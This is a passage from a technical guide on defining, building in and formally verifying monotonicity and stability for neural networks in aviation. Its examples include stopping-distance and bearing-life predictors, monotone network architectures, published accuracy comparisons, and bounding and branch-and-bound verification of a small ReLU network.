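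These definitions may change. EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August 2026, that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. In its paper for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference in September 2026, EASA still called the issue "Proposed". Applicants should name the issue whose definitions they use and compare the wording again when the new issue becomes final.

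### Monotonicity

Applicants cannot simply cite an official definition of monotonicity. The robustness clause of ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, though ISO/IEC notes that the list is not exhaustive, and the glossary in EASA's Issue 02 has no entry for the term. The requirement therefore has to include its own definition. The most general is the pairwise form, here for an output that must not fall as input *i* rises:

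for all *x*, *x′* in *D* with *x′*ᵢ ≥ *x*ᵢ and *x′*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ for every other input *j*: *f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*)

If the output must not rise, the last inequality is reversed. Partial monotonicity requires monotonicity in only some inputs. For stopping distance, an engineer could impose it for speed and mass but not for brake pressure, whose effect can change direction.

The derivative form requires that the slope of the output with respect to input *i* never be negative:

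∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D*

*A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) accordingly treats partial monotonicity as one application of its method for certifying positivity conditions. A ReLU network has no slope at its kinks, but it is continuous, so it is non-decreasing if its slope is non-negative on every straight piece. The toy network has slopes of 0, 3 and −1, so it fails on the piece with slope −1.

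The derivative form is only reliable for a continuous function. If software rounds the output, the function becomes a step function. Suppose a prediction drops from 100 m to 90 m at one speed and is constant everywhere else. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the prediction satisfies the derivative form even though it violates the pairwise form.

Inputs that can take only a few values, such as the number of working brakes, have no slope, so they also need the pairwise form. If the number of working brakes ranges from zero to four, the engineer has to compare only neighbouring values (four with three, three with two, and so on). If the predicted distance does not fall at any of these four steps, it cannot fall between four brakes and none. An input without a natural order, such as the aircraft type, cannot have a monotonicity requirement.

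A tolerance τ weakens the pairwise form to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*) − τ, for example to allow for rounding. The weakened condition has to hold for all pairs, however far apart. If testers compared only speeds up to 2 m/s apart, the toy network would pass with a tolerance of 2 m, although its prediction falls by 10 m between 30 and 40 m/s. Small permitted drops can add up in the same way when a discrete input has many steps.

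*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, the Collins Aerospace paper on bearing life, uses "monotonicity" in two senses. It can mean that a condition indicator (a measure of wear such as vibration) rises within a time window, which is a property of the data. It can also describe how the predicted remaining life depends on the indicator, which is a property of the network.

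Even the second sense leaves a choice between two formulas. The pointwise form compares two windows *w* and *w′* reading by reading:

if *w′*ₜ ≥ *w*ₜ at every time *t*, then *f*(*w′*) ≤ *f*(*w*)

The trend form compares windows that end at the same reading and requires that a steeper climb never lengthen the predicted life. This can conflict with the pointwise form. Suppose one bearing has the readings 4, 4, 4 and another has 2, 3, 4. The second bearing's predicted life must not be shorter under the pointwise form, because none of its readings is higher, but it must not be longer under the trend form, because its vibration is climbing. A network that satisfies both forms must predict the same life for both bearings, so it cannot use the earlier readings to detect a steady climb. The trend form is the better choice for engineers who want the estimator to react to how fast wear is growing.

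Another version of monotonicity requires that successive estimates of remaining life not rise over time. The star-based study checks a local version of this for the turbine engine by comparing the possible range of the estimate at one time with a line fitted through earlier estimates. This differs from monotonicity in an input because the whole input window changes between two estimates. The requirement is not always reasonable, since an estimate may correctly rise if the engine begins to run under a lighter load.

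### Comparing two runs of the same network

A single run of the network can violate a requirement on the output range. If the predicted life must be under 50 hours when vibration is above the alarm level, one such input with a prediction of 80 hours is a counterexample. Showing a monotonicity violation takes at least two runs. The toy network's prediction of 70 m at 40 m/s breaks the requirement only because the same network predicts 80 m at 30 m/s. Monotonicity is therefore a relational property, meaning one that compares two or more runs. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty because it applies to sets of runs rather than to individual runs. *vPALs* (2024), a paper on learned systems for managing computing resources, makes a similar distinction between monotonicity and reachability, which requires that an input meeting one condition lead to an output meeting another.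 In ISO/IEC 24029-2, "reachability" instead refers to whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in its environment.

Because the comparison is pairwise, each test case must consist of two inputs. A monitor that receives only the live input and output cannot detect a violation during operation unless it runs the network again on a changed input. Proving the property globally is also harder because a tool has to analyse two copies of the network together.

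Global stability is relational for the same reason, but local stability is not. Once the engineer has chosen *x* = 20 m/s and computed *f*(*x*) = 50 m, local stability with ε = 2 m/s and δ = 6 m is an ordinary range requirement that the output stay between 44 m and 56 m for speeds from 18 to 22 m/s. Local monotonicity is also a range requirement, because the output must be at least 50 m for every speed from 20 to 22 m/s.

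The Collins Aerospace paper uses this simplification, but its checks around test points can miss violations between other pairs of inputs. With test points at 20 and 25 m/s and upward shifts of 5 m/s, the toy network passes every check because its prediction doesn't begin to fall until 30 m/s. The paper leaves empirical evidence for this replacement and a mathematical bound on its error to future work.

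### How monotonicity can settle a stability check

Neither property implies the other. The toy network is stable but not monotone, while a network that predicts 500 m at every speed up to 50 m/s and 900 m at higher speeds is monotone but not stable. Monotonicity does make stability much easier to check, because if *f* is monotone in every input that can be wrong, its largest and smallest values over a box lie at two opposite corners.

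The proof starts at any point in the box and moves each input in turn to the end of its range that lengthens the predicted stop. No step can reduce the prediction, and every starting point leads to the same corner, so that corner has the highest prediction in the box. Moving every input the other way leads to the corner with the lowest.

As an example, let *f* be the stopping-distance formula itself, *m*·*v*²/(2*F*), where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed and *F* the braking force. The distance rises with mass and speed and falls with force. The measured values are 70 m/s, 60 tonnes and 150 kN, which give 980 m. The speed may be wrong by 1 m/s, and the mass and the force by 1% each. The table shows how the distance changes when the inputs move to the unfavourable ends of their ranges.

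| Inputs at their unfavourable end | Stopping distance (m) | Increase (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 989.8 | 9.8 |
| Force | 989.9 | 9.9 |
| Speed | 1,008.2 | 28.2 |
| Mass and force | 999.8 | 19.8 |
| Speed and mass | 1,018.3 | 38.3 |
| Speed and force | 1,018.4 | 38.4 |
| All three | 1,028.6 | 48.6 |

The opposite corner, with all three inputs at their favourable ends, gives 933.3 m, which is 46.7 m below the starting value. These two evaluations bound the output for every input in the box, so a stability limit of 50 m holds and a limit of 40 m does not. Two evaluations would still be enough with 20 uncertain inputs, when the box would have more than a million corners.

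The limit of 40 m fails only when all three inputs are wrong together. Testing one input at a time, or even every pair, would not have found the violation, so covering pairs alone would not be sufficient. According to EASA's concept paper, as quoted in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, verification is expected to cover all pairs of parameters of the operating domain and, for stability, the whole domain as well.

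Checking corners is unreliable without monotonicity. The toy network gives 50 m at 20 m/s and 70 m at 40 m/s, but reaches 80 m in between. If a network is monotone in only some of the uncertain inputs, the engineer can set the monotone inputs to their corner values and search over the rest. If it is monotone in 18 of 20 inputs, the search covers only the other two.

Monotonicity can also allow a finite number of evaluations to prove a property over the whole input range. Suppose an engineer has proved that a network is monotone in speed, its only input, and has computed its prediction every 0.1 m/s from 0 to 80 m/s. Any two speeds within 1 m/s of each other lie between two grid points at most 1.1 m/s apart, so their predictions differ by no more than the predictions at those points. If the predictions equal *v*²/5, the largest difference between two such grid points is 35.0 m, between 78.9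 and 80 m/s. The 801 evaluations therefore prove the 40 m limit for every such pair of speeds in the range. The true maximum is 31.8 m, and a finer grid would give a bound closer to it. Like dense testing, the method is practical only for a few inputs.

### Defining the operating domain

Every global formula begins with "for every *x* in *D*", so the value of a proof depends on how well *D* is defined. EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the conditions for the whole AI-based system, from the operational design domain of the learned component. The operational design domain includes the range and distribution of each parameter and, where appropriate, how the range of one depends on the value of another. ISO/IEC also requires the domain's attributes to be clearly defined. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the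 component's domain a key part of the developer's argument, but finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for defining it.

The simplest domain is a box with a minimum and a maximum for each input, but it usually contains combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, suppose landing speeds range from 60 to 80 m/s and masses from 45 to 75 tonnes. If the landing speed is always within 3 m/s of 70·√(*m*/60), with *m* in tonnes, less than a third of the box corresponds to real landings. The rest includes light aircraft landing very fast and heavy ones landing very slowly.

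A proof over a box that is too large is still valid, because a property that holds for every input in the box also holds for the real ones. However, a verification tool may report counterexamples that cannot occur. Adding the relation between mass and speed to the definition of *D* and running the tool again is better than dismissing each counterexample by hand, because a reviewer can then examine the relation. Impossible or excluded combinations may also obey different physics, and a network forced to satisfy the property there may lose accuracy elsewhere. A domain that is too small is worse, because the proof does not cover some real inputs.

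A narrow domain can make a monotonicity requirement trivially true. Suppose *D* contained only landings at exactly 70·√(*m*/60) m/s. A 60-tonne aircraft would land at 70 m/s and a 66-tonne one at 73.4 m/s. No two inputs in *D* would differ in speed alone or in mass alone, so any network would satisfy the pairwise form, even one that predicted a shorter stop for the heavier and faster aircraft. To prevent this, the engineer can impose monotonicity on the larger box, or compare inputs in which mass and speed rise together.

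The formula should also cover sensor readings just outside the domain. When an aircraft is at the maximum speed of 80 m/s, its sensor may read 81 m/s. In EASA's definition of model stability, *x* and *x′* both belong to the same set *X*. If *X* ended at 80 m/s, the definition would not cover this reading. The engineer should therefore let the true speed range over *D* and the reading over *D* extended by ε. A tool that divides the domain into small boxes and proves stability in each can similarly miss pairs of neighbouring inputs that lie in different boxes. Extending each box by ε covers these pairs.

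Some developers avoid a continuous domain. The safety-net method evaluates the trained model on every point of a discretised input space, so *D* is a finite list. The tests are conclusive for the installed system only if it also rounds every input to a value on the list before the network receives it.

The relations between parameters are often the hardest part to write down, since they can depend on processes as complicated as the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operating conditions instead. Each recorded condition *i* gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(*x*), which is 1 at the recorded condition and approaches zero far away from it. The method combines the *N* functions into one score:

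α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) · (1 − α₂(*x*)) · … · (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.5 at some point, the score there is 0.75. An input belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-out data to set the threshold so that at most a stated share of future valid conditions, such as 10%, falls outside the domain. If they also know of conditions that the domain must exclude, the method narrows the functions with the most influence at those conditions until the scores there fall below the threshold.

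The obvious alternative is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on data for a vertical collision avoidance system, with one region left out. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the held-out points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the new method and 0.55% when the new method was also given other points from the region as examples of what to exclude. This is a large improvement for a monitor that decides whether the network may operate.

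A proof needs the opposite safeguard, against leaving out real conditions. With a threshold set for 10% false exclusions, the learned domain contained only 59% of the validation points in the vertical system's known domain, and 46% for a horizontal system. The recorded flights had not covered large parts of the known domain, so a proof restricted to the learned domain would not apply there. The 10% target did not prevent this because it refers to conditions similar to the recorded ones.

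Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their region is based on where data are dense rather than where operation is safe, so it includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and excludes valid ones that were not. They have not tested how mislabelled data or conditions that change after development affect it. For stability and monotonicity, it is therefore safer to start from the full parameter ranges in the system specification and remove a combination only when an engineer can explain why it cannot occur. Recorded data can suggest which combinations to examine, but a combination's absence from the recordings is not a sufficient reason to leave it out of the proof.

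## Designing a model that has the property by construction

To meet a stability or monotonicity requirement, developers can either choose a type of network that has the property whatever its weights are, or train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it has the property. In the first case, the evidence is a short mathematical argument about the network's structure and a check that the software has that structure. The argument covers every input, even for a large network, and remains valid after retraining. However, the structure restricts what the network can learn, which may make it less accurate. An ordinary network has no such restriction, but the proof may fail or take too long, and developers have to repeat it whenever they retrain.

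### Non-negative weights

*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces the oldest construction to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. In that design, every weight is zero or positive, and the activation (the curve inside each unit) never falls as its input rises. A higher speed then cannot lower the sum entering any first-layer unit or that unit's output, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the prediction. The toy stopping-distance network fails because it has a weight of −4, which this rule forbids. A script can check the whole network by reading the signs of its weights.

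The first layer can also handle inputs with other requirements. If increasing the braking force must never lengthen the predicted stop, all first-layer weights on braking force must be zero or negative. First-layer weights on an input with no required direction can have any sign.

Requiring non-negative weights excludes too many functions when the activations are ReLUs. A ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as its input rises, and a ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex too. Such a network can approximate a stopping distance of *v*²/5, but not a brake whose force is 0 at zero pressure, 80 kN at half pressure and 100 kN at full pressure. On a convex curve, the value at half pressure cannot exceed the average of the values at the two ends. The fit with the smallest maximum error is 15, 65 and 115 kN, which is wrong by 15 kN at all three pressures, and adding units does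 not reduce that error. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show the same failure for the curve *x*³ between −1 and 1, where going from 2 to 32 units brought no significant improvement.

S-shaped activations, which flatten at both ends, remove this restriction. With enough layers and units, such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function. They are harder to train because training relies on the activations' slopes, which are almost zero on the flat parts. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, add that the network's output is bounded, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the training data. A stopping-distance prediction that levels off above the highest training speed would still be monotone but dangerously short.

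### Min-max networks and lattices

Min-max networks, which Sill introduced in 1997, combine rising straight lines by taking minimums and maximums, which keeps the result rising. With pressure *p* running from 0 to 1, the formula min(160*p*, 60 + 40*p*) gives brake forces of 0, 80 and 100 kN at *p* = 0, 0.5 and 1. Minimums produce curves that flatten and maximums produce curves that steepen, so combinations can approximate any continuous monotone function. Training is difficult because only one line determines the output at a given input, so each training example adjusts only that line. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a smooth version that Igel published in 2024 fixed this problem.

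*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) develops the idea into Max-Monotone Networks. Each branch of the network takes the largest of several linear functions with non-negative weights and passes it through a small one-input network, also with non-negative weights. The smallest branch value is the output. One branch uses the largest raw input instead, so developers would first have to put quantities such as speed and mass on a common scale.

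Alavi and colleagues use these networks as barrier certificates, functions that prove a system never reaches an unsafe state. Because the system and the certificate are both monotone, checking the corners of a box also covers the points inside it. This let them certify a model of 13,659 coupled oscillators with 13,666 simulator queries. Their benchmarks measure running time and the number of queries, not how accurately such a network would predict a braking distance.

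A lattice is a look-up table that stores a learned value for each corner of a box and interpolates between them. It is monotone in an input such as speed if the value never falls along any edge on which that input rises. A lattice with *D* inputs has at least 2^*D* corners, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Deep lattice networks therefore combine lattices with simple curves that rescale the inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana wrote that these networks were the most widely used method in practice at the time, but that they were rigid and needed a very large number of parameters.

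### Mixed activations

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the non-negative weights and use three activations within each layer. The first is a ReLU. The second is its mirror image, min(0, *x*), whose slope never increases. The third follows the input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. All three are non-decreasing, so the original argument for monotonicity still holds, but the network can now produce curves that steepen, flatten or do both. They prove that the network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain. It has no more weights than an ordinary network of the same size, and the training procedure does not change.

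Sartor and colleagues have since proved that the third activation is unnecessary. Four layers are enough if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image. A network with non-positive weights and ordinary ReLUs also works if it has an even number of layers. Each layer reverses the direction of monotonicity, so a second layer restores it. The reversal also has the same effect as mirroring the ReLU between the two layers.

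They also propose a layer whose weights can have either sign:

*y* = *W*⁺ · σ(*x*) + *W*⁻ · σ(−*x*) + *b*

Here, σ is the activation, *W*⁺ contains the positive weights and *W*⁻ the negative ones. As *x* rises, σ(−*x*) falls or stays the same, and the negative weight turns a fall into a rise. The formula makes training less sensitive to the starting weights. However, an assessor can no longer confirm monotonicity by checking the signs of the weights, and has to check that the installed software implements the formula.

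### Lipschitz-bounded layers

None of these constructions limits how steeply the output can rise, so developers build in stability by restricting how much each layer can amplify a change. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) describes one scheme in which every first-layer weight lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights entering each later unit add up to at most 1.

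If one input changes by 1, the sum entering each first-layer unit changes by at most 1, and a ReLU does not amplify that change. Each later unit changes by no more than the largest change it receives, so the output also changes by at most 1. Multiplying the output by a constant λ makes the limit λ. When several inputs change, their effects can add up, so the limit is λ times the sum of the absolute changes.

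ReLU networks lose too much flexibility under these limits. For example, they cannot reproduce |*x*|. The usual construction is max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), but its two output weights of 1 add up to 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. Halving them gives |*x*|/2, which is only half as steep as the limit allows. Nolte and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of units. If two units contain *x* and −*x*, the larger value after sorting is |*x*|, and a single output weight of 1 is enough.

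*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) calls a function with several outputs monotone if, between any two inputs, the inner product of the change in input and the change in output is never negative. The function (*x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₁ + *x*₂) has this property, but its first output falls as *x*₂ rises. A theorem about this kind of monotonicity would therefore not support a claim that predicted stopping distance never falls as speed rises.

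### Adding a straight line to a Lipschitz network

A Lipschitz-bounded network can become monotone through one simple addition, which *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) introduced and Nolte and colleagues developed further. Let *g* be a network whose slope in speed *v* always lies between −1 and 1, and define

*f*(*v*) = *g*(*v*) + *v*

The slope of *f* then lies between 0 and 2, so *f* cannot decrease. This also holds at kinks, where *g* has no slope, because if the speed rises by *h*, *g* can fall by at most *h*, and the added term rises by exactly *h*. In general, if *g* has a limit of λ, developers add λ times each input that must raise the output and subtract λ times each input that must lower it. They add no term for the other inputs.

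The slope of *f* can be up to 2λ. The true stopping distance rises by 32 m per m/s at 80 m/s, so λ must be at least 16 for *f* to match it. A stability limit of 40 m per m/s requires λ to be at most 20. With λ = 20, the network satisfies both the monotonicity requirement and the stability limit for speed by construction.

If λ were only 10, the prediction could rise by at most 600 m between 50 and 80 m/s, while the true distance rises by 780 m. A network that was correct at 50 m/s would then underestimate the distance at 80 m/s by at least 180 m.

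With several monotone inputs, the limit on *g* has to apply to each input separately. If the output should be flat in both speed and mass in some region, the slope of *g* there must be −λ in both inputs. A limit of λ based on straight-line distance would forbid this, because the combined slope is about 1.41λ.

The LHCb experiment at CERN uses this architecture to select collision data in real time, at about 40 terabits per second. Particles of interest typically travel some distance before they decay, so the physicists wanted the network's score to rise with that distance. In a simplified version with two inputs, an ordinary network rejected candidates that had travelled very far, but the monotone network did not.

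*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* notes that these constructions take a fixed list of inputs. For a bearing, developers can treat 30 vibration readings as 30 inputs and require that a rise in any of them never lengthen the predicted life. To require instead that a steeper rise over time never lengthen the predicted life, they can replace the earlier readings with one input that measures how steeply vibration has risen.

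### Methods that only encourage the property

Instead of restricting the network, developers can add a penalty to the training loss. For stopping distance, the penalty could be the sum of max(0, −slope in speed) over a set of sample points, which is zero when the prediction rises or stays flat at every point. This works with any kind of network, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction behaves this way at speeds between or beyond the sampled ones.

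Adding sample points reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In a representative run in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), the penalty at the sampled points became small while violations persisted on a denser grid. A model can also violate the constraint even when its training data satisfy it. The bearing-health values used for training in *A Semi-Supervised Approach with Monotonic Constraints for Improved Remaining Useful Life Estimation* only decreased, but the model's predictions sometimes showed a worn bearing recovering.

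Counterexample-guided training searches for violations more systematically. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues use a logical solver to find pairs of inputs that break the requirement. They add these pairs to the training data with corrected target values and train again. Retraining can leave some violations in place or create new ones, so they also enforce monotonicity each time the network makes a prediction. For example, this step could raise the toy network's prediction at 40 m/s from 70 m to 80 m, its highest prediction at any lower speed.

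This correction guarantees monotonicity, but it requires solver queries during operation. Nolte and colleagues point out that the computing time grows steeply with the size of the network and the number of monotone inputs. The correction is therefore poorly suited to a flight computer that must finish each calculation before a fixed deadline. Without it, a network trained by penalties or counterexamples still needs a proof after training. The "certified monotonic networks" method, which Liu and colleagues published in 2020, combines training and proof by increasing the penalty and retraining until a solver can prove monotonicity.

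### The cost in accuracy

Sartor and colleagues compared several monotone methods on public datasets. The table shows their results for predicting reoffending (COMPAS), loan defaults, heart disease and car fuel economy (Auto MPG). Higher is better in the first three columns, and lower is better in the last.

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan defaults, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Auto MPG, mean squared error |
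|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped activation | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 13.34 |
| Mixed activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 8.37 |
| Lipschitz plus linear (Nolte and colleagues) | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.58 |
| Layer with weights of either sign (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 |
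| Certified monotonic network | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | – |

The choice of method hardly matters for COMPAS and loan defaults, but it matters a good deal for fuel economy, where the typical error is about 2.7 miles per gallon for the best method and 3.7 for the lattice. The older min-max and lattice methods perform worst overall. Built-in monotonicity does not require a large network. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy on COMPAS with 37 parameters, compared with 68.8% for a certified network with 23,112.

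The table has no unconstrained network, so it does not show how monotonicity itself affects accuracy. Other evidence is mixed. In the LHCb example, the monotone models detected a few per cent fewer of the wanted decays overall than the ordinary network, but their detection rate was nearly uniform at long lifetimes. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* fitted its data more closely with its own training method than with a built-in monotone architecture, and found no violations on a dense grid. This is evidence that the architecture loses some accuracy, although a grid check does not prove that the trained model is monotone everywhere. Sivaraman and colleagues, by contrast, found that using monotonicity in training can improve a model. This is plausible when data are scarce and the direction of the constraint is correct, because the constraint then excludes only wrong functions. None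 of these datasets comes from an aircraft or a train, so developers have to measure the effect on their own data.

### Training a network never to underestimate

Monotonicity can also help to guarantee a one-sided bound. For the Airbus braking-distance network that Ducoffe describes, penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates during training reduced the estimated share of underestimates only from 55% to 53%. Raising every prediction by a fixed amount worked much better, but it increased the mean squared error from about 5 to between 94 and 142. The shift gives a statistical guarantee that the probability of an underestimate is at most 4 in 10,000 for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data.

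Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, guarantee that a network never underestimates a reference model anywhere in the input domain. They assume that the reference model's output never falls as any input rises, and they give the network the same property by training it with non-negative weights. They then divide the domain into boxes and require the network's prediction at each box's lowest corner to be at least the reference value at its highest corner.

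If the true stopping distance is *v*²/5 and a box covers speeds from 70 to 71 m/s, the network must predict at least 1,008.2 m at 70 m/s, which is the longest true distance in the box. Its prediction cannot decrease as speed increases, so it cannot underestimate the distance anywhere in the box. Training does not ensure that this condition holds at the lowest corner of every box, but there are finitely many corners, and developers can check them afterwards.

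The guarantee requires overestimating by at least 28.2 m at 70 m/s. A box 0.1 m/s wide would reduce this to 2.8 m, but small boxes require a lot of computation when there are several inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. An ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 and overestimated 65.1% of the test points. The network with the guarantee had an error of 309.3, which they considered acceptable for the application.

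Most of that increase comes from the boxes. The required values were on average 262.7 above the reference values at the same points, before any error from the network. The grid of 150,000 points has only about seven values per input, and halving the boxes' width in all six dimensions would multiply their number by 64. Gauffriau and colleagues also tried an algorithm that makes boxes small only where the reference changes quickly. In the aircraft test, it could use only the existing data points, and the error rose to 445.7.

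### What an assessor still has to check

A built-in property depends on the assumptions of its theorem, and ordinary software changes can violate them. GELU, a popular alternative to ReLU, decreases slightly over part of its negative range, so replacing ReLU with GELU invalidates the argument that non-negative weights make a network monotonic. The training algorithm in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* keeps a set of raw weights and computes limited weights from them at each step. The guarantee holds only for the limited weights, so the installed software must use those and not the raw weights, which developers may export by mistake. The assessor also needs evidence that the property still holds after rounding in the installed software.

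Evidence that a trained network is accurate has to come from testing it. A theorem that its type of network can approximate any monotone function does not show that training found a good approximation.

The assessor then has to follow the calculation from the sensor to the final output, including any steps before and after the constrained layers. Suppose the software also computes the time *t* to the runway end by dividing the remaining 2,000 m by the speed *v*, and gives the network both values. The network's formula, 5*v* + 30*t*, rises with speed when *t* is fixed. But *t* falls as speed rises, so the prediction drops from 1,300 m at 60 m/s to 1,150 m at 80 m/s, and the complete component lacks the property even though the network has it.

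Rescaling can also change a stability limit. If the software divides speed by 100 before passing it to the network, a limit of 40 m per m/s becomes 4,000 m per unit of the scaled input. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values between other layers, can break monotonicity because its learned scale factor can be negative, which reverses the direction of an input's effect.

Finally, the assessor has to check that the developers imposed the right direction on the right input. Stopping distance falls with headwind and rises with tailwind. If the developers take a positive wind value to mean headwind but the aircraft supplies tailwind as positive, the network will never predict a longer stop when the tailwind increases. Training data cannot correct this, because the constraint overrides the data. Comparing the network with an unconstrained one can reveal the mistake. If the constrained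 network is much less accurate and the unconstrained one consistently shows the opposite trend, engineers should re-examine the physics and the sign convention before they accept the guarantee.

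## Proving the property on a trained network

If a network's structure does not guarantee stability or monotonicity, the evidence has to come from analyzing its trained weights. Verification tools usually search for a counterexample first, because searching takes little computation. If they find none, they calculate bounds on the output, and where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into smaller ones. The result is a proof, a counterexample, or no answer in the time available.

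A network with two units is enough to show how this works:

*f*(*v*, *m*) = 2·ReLU(*v* + *m*) − 3·ReLU(*v* − 0.8)

Here *v* is speed and *m* is mass, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the output is a scaled stopping distance. At *v* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.5, the output is 2.6. Suppose errors of up to 0.1 in each input must not change this output by more than 0.5. The tool must then show that the output stays between 2.1 and 3.1 for all speeds from 0.7 to 0.9 and all masses from 0.4 to 0.6.

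### Searching for a counterexample

A single run of the network takes very little time, and one input that violates the requirement is enough to refute it. Anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input, without trusting the tool that found it. Most tools search for such an input with projected gradient descent rather than by trying inputs at random. From a starting input, the tool calculates how the output changes with each input value and takes a small step that brings the output closer to the limit. If the step leaves the permitted range, the tool moves to the nearest permitted input.

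This kind of search can get stuck at a local minimum. If it starts at a speed of 0.75 and looks for low outputs, it reduces both speed and mass and reaches an output of 2.2 at *v* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.4. If it starts at 0.85, where the output falls as speed rises, it ends at *v* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.4 with an output of 2.3. If the lower limit on the output were 2.25, the second search would miss the violation that the first one finds.

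Tools therefore restart the search from many points, but a failed search still doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard searches. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches by projected gradient descent, found none of them, while the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

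### Bounding the output

Interval bounds are the simplest kind. To compute them, the tool passes ranges through the network instead of single values. In the example, the first unit outputs between 1.1 and 1.5, and the second between 0 and 0.1. The lower bound on the result is therefore 2·1.1 − 3·0.1 = 1.9, and the upper bound is 2·1.5 − 3·0 = 3.0. The upper bound is within the limit of 3.1, but the lower bound is below the limit of 2.1, so the check is inconclusive.

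No permitted input produces an output of 1.9, so this bound is not a counterexample. The calculation combines a speed of 0.7 in the first unit with a speed of 0.9 in the second, but the aircraft cannot have both speeds at once. The output actually ranges from 2.2 to 2.8.

Linear relaxation avoids much of this error by keeping each unit's output tied to the inputs. The first unit is always on in this region, so its output is exactly *v* + *m*. The second is off below 0.8 and on above it. Its curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

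ReLU(*v* − 0.8) ≤ 0.5·(*v* − 0.8) + 0.05

Replacing the second unit with this line gives a lower bound for the whole network:

*f*(*v*, *m*) ≥ 2·(*v* + *m*) − 1.5·(*v* − 0.8) − 0.15 = 0.5*v* + 2*m* + 1.05

The minimum of the right-hand side is 2.2, at *v* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.4, and is enough to prove the lower limit.

The upper bound on *f* requires a line below the ReLU, and any line α·(*v* − 0.8) with a slope α between 0 and 1 works. With α = 0, the upper bound is 3.0, the same as before. With α = 2/3, the terms in *v* cancel and the bound becomes 2*m* + 1.6, which is at most 2.8. α,β-CROWN optimises such slopes automatically. In this tiny network the best slopes give the exact range, but in a deep network every layer of relaxed units adds some error, and the bounds may again be too loose.

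### Splitting the problem

The tool can then split an input's range and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. The table shows the interval bounds after a split at a speed of 0.8.

| Speed | First unit | Second unit | Bounds on *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 0 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 2.1 to 3.0 |

Both parts stay between 2.1 and 3.1, so the network is stable at this point. However, the lower bound of 2.1 leaves no margin. A tool that rounds its bounds outwards to allow for its arithmetic errors would get slightly less than 2.1, so it would have to split the upper part again at 0.85, which raises the lower bound to 2.2.

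The choice of split affects the bound. Dividing the mass range at 0.5 would leave the lower bound for the lighter half at 1.9, because the uncertainty comes from the second unit, which does not depend on mass.

Splitting inputs works well when a network has few of them. With thousands of pixels it would create far too many parts, so tools split on the units instead, treating a unit as on in one case and off in the other. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small networks and units for larger ReLU networks. Once every unit in a part has a fixed state, the network is linear there and the tool can calculate its exact range. For speeds above 0.8, for example, *f* equals 2.4 − *v* + 2*m*, which ranges from 2.3 to 2.8 in the second part of the table.

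Branch and bound can therefore settle any such requirement on a ReLU network, given enough time. A tool is complete if it always reaches an answer eventually, and sound if its proofs are always correct. SuperSimple is incomplete because it calculates bounds but never splits.

A different exact method hands the whole problem to an optimisation solver. For each undecided unit, the tool adds a variable *a* that can only be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If *z* = *v* − 0.8 is the input of the second unit and *y* its output, the constraints are:

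*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ *z*,  *y* ≤ 0.1·*a*,  *y* ≤ *z* + 0.1·(1 − *a*)

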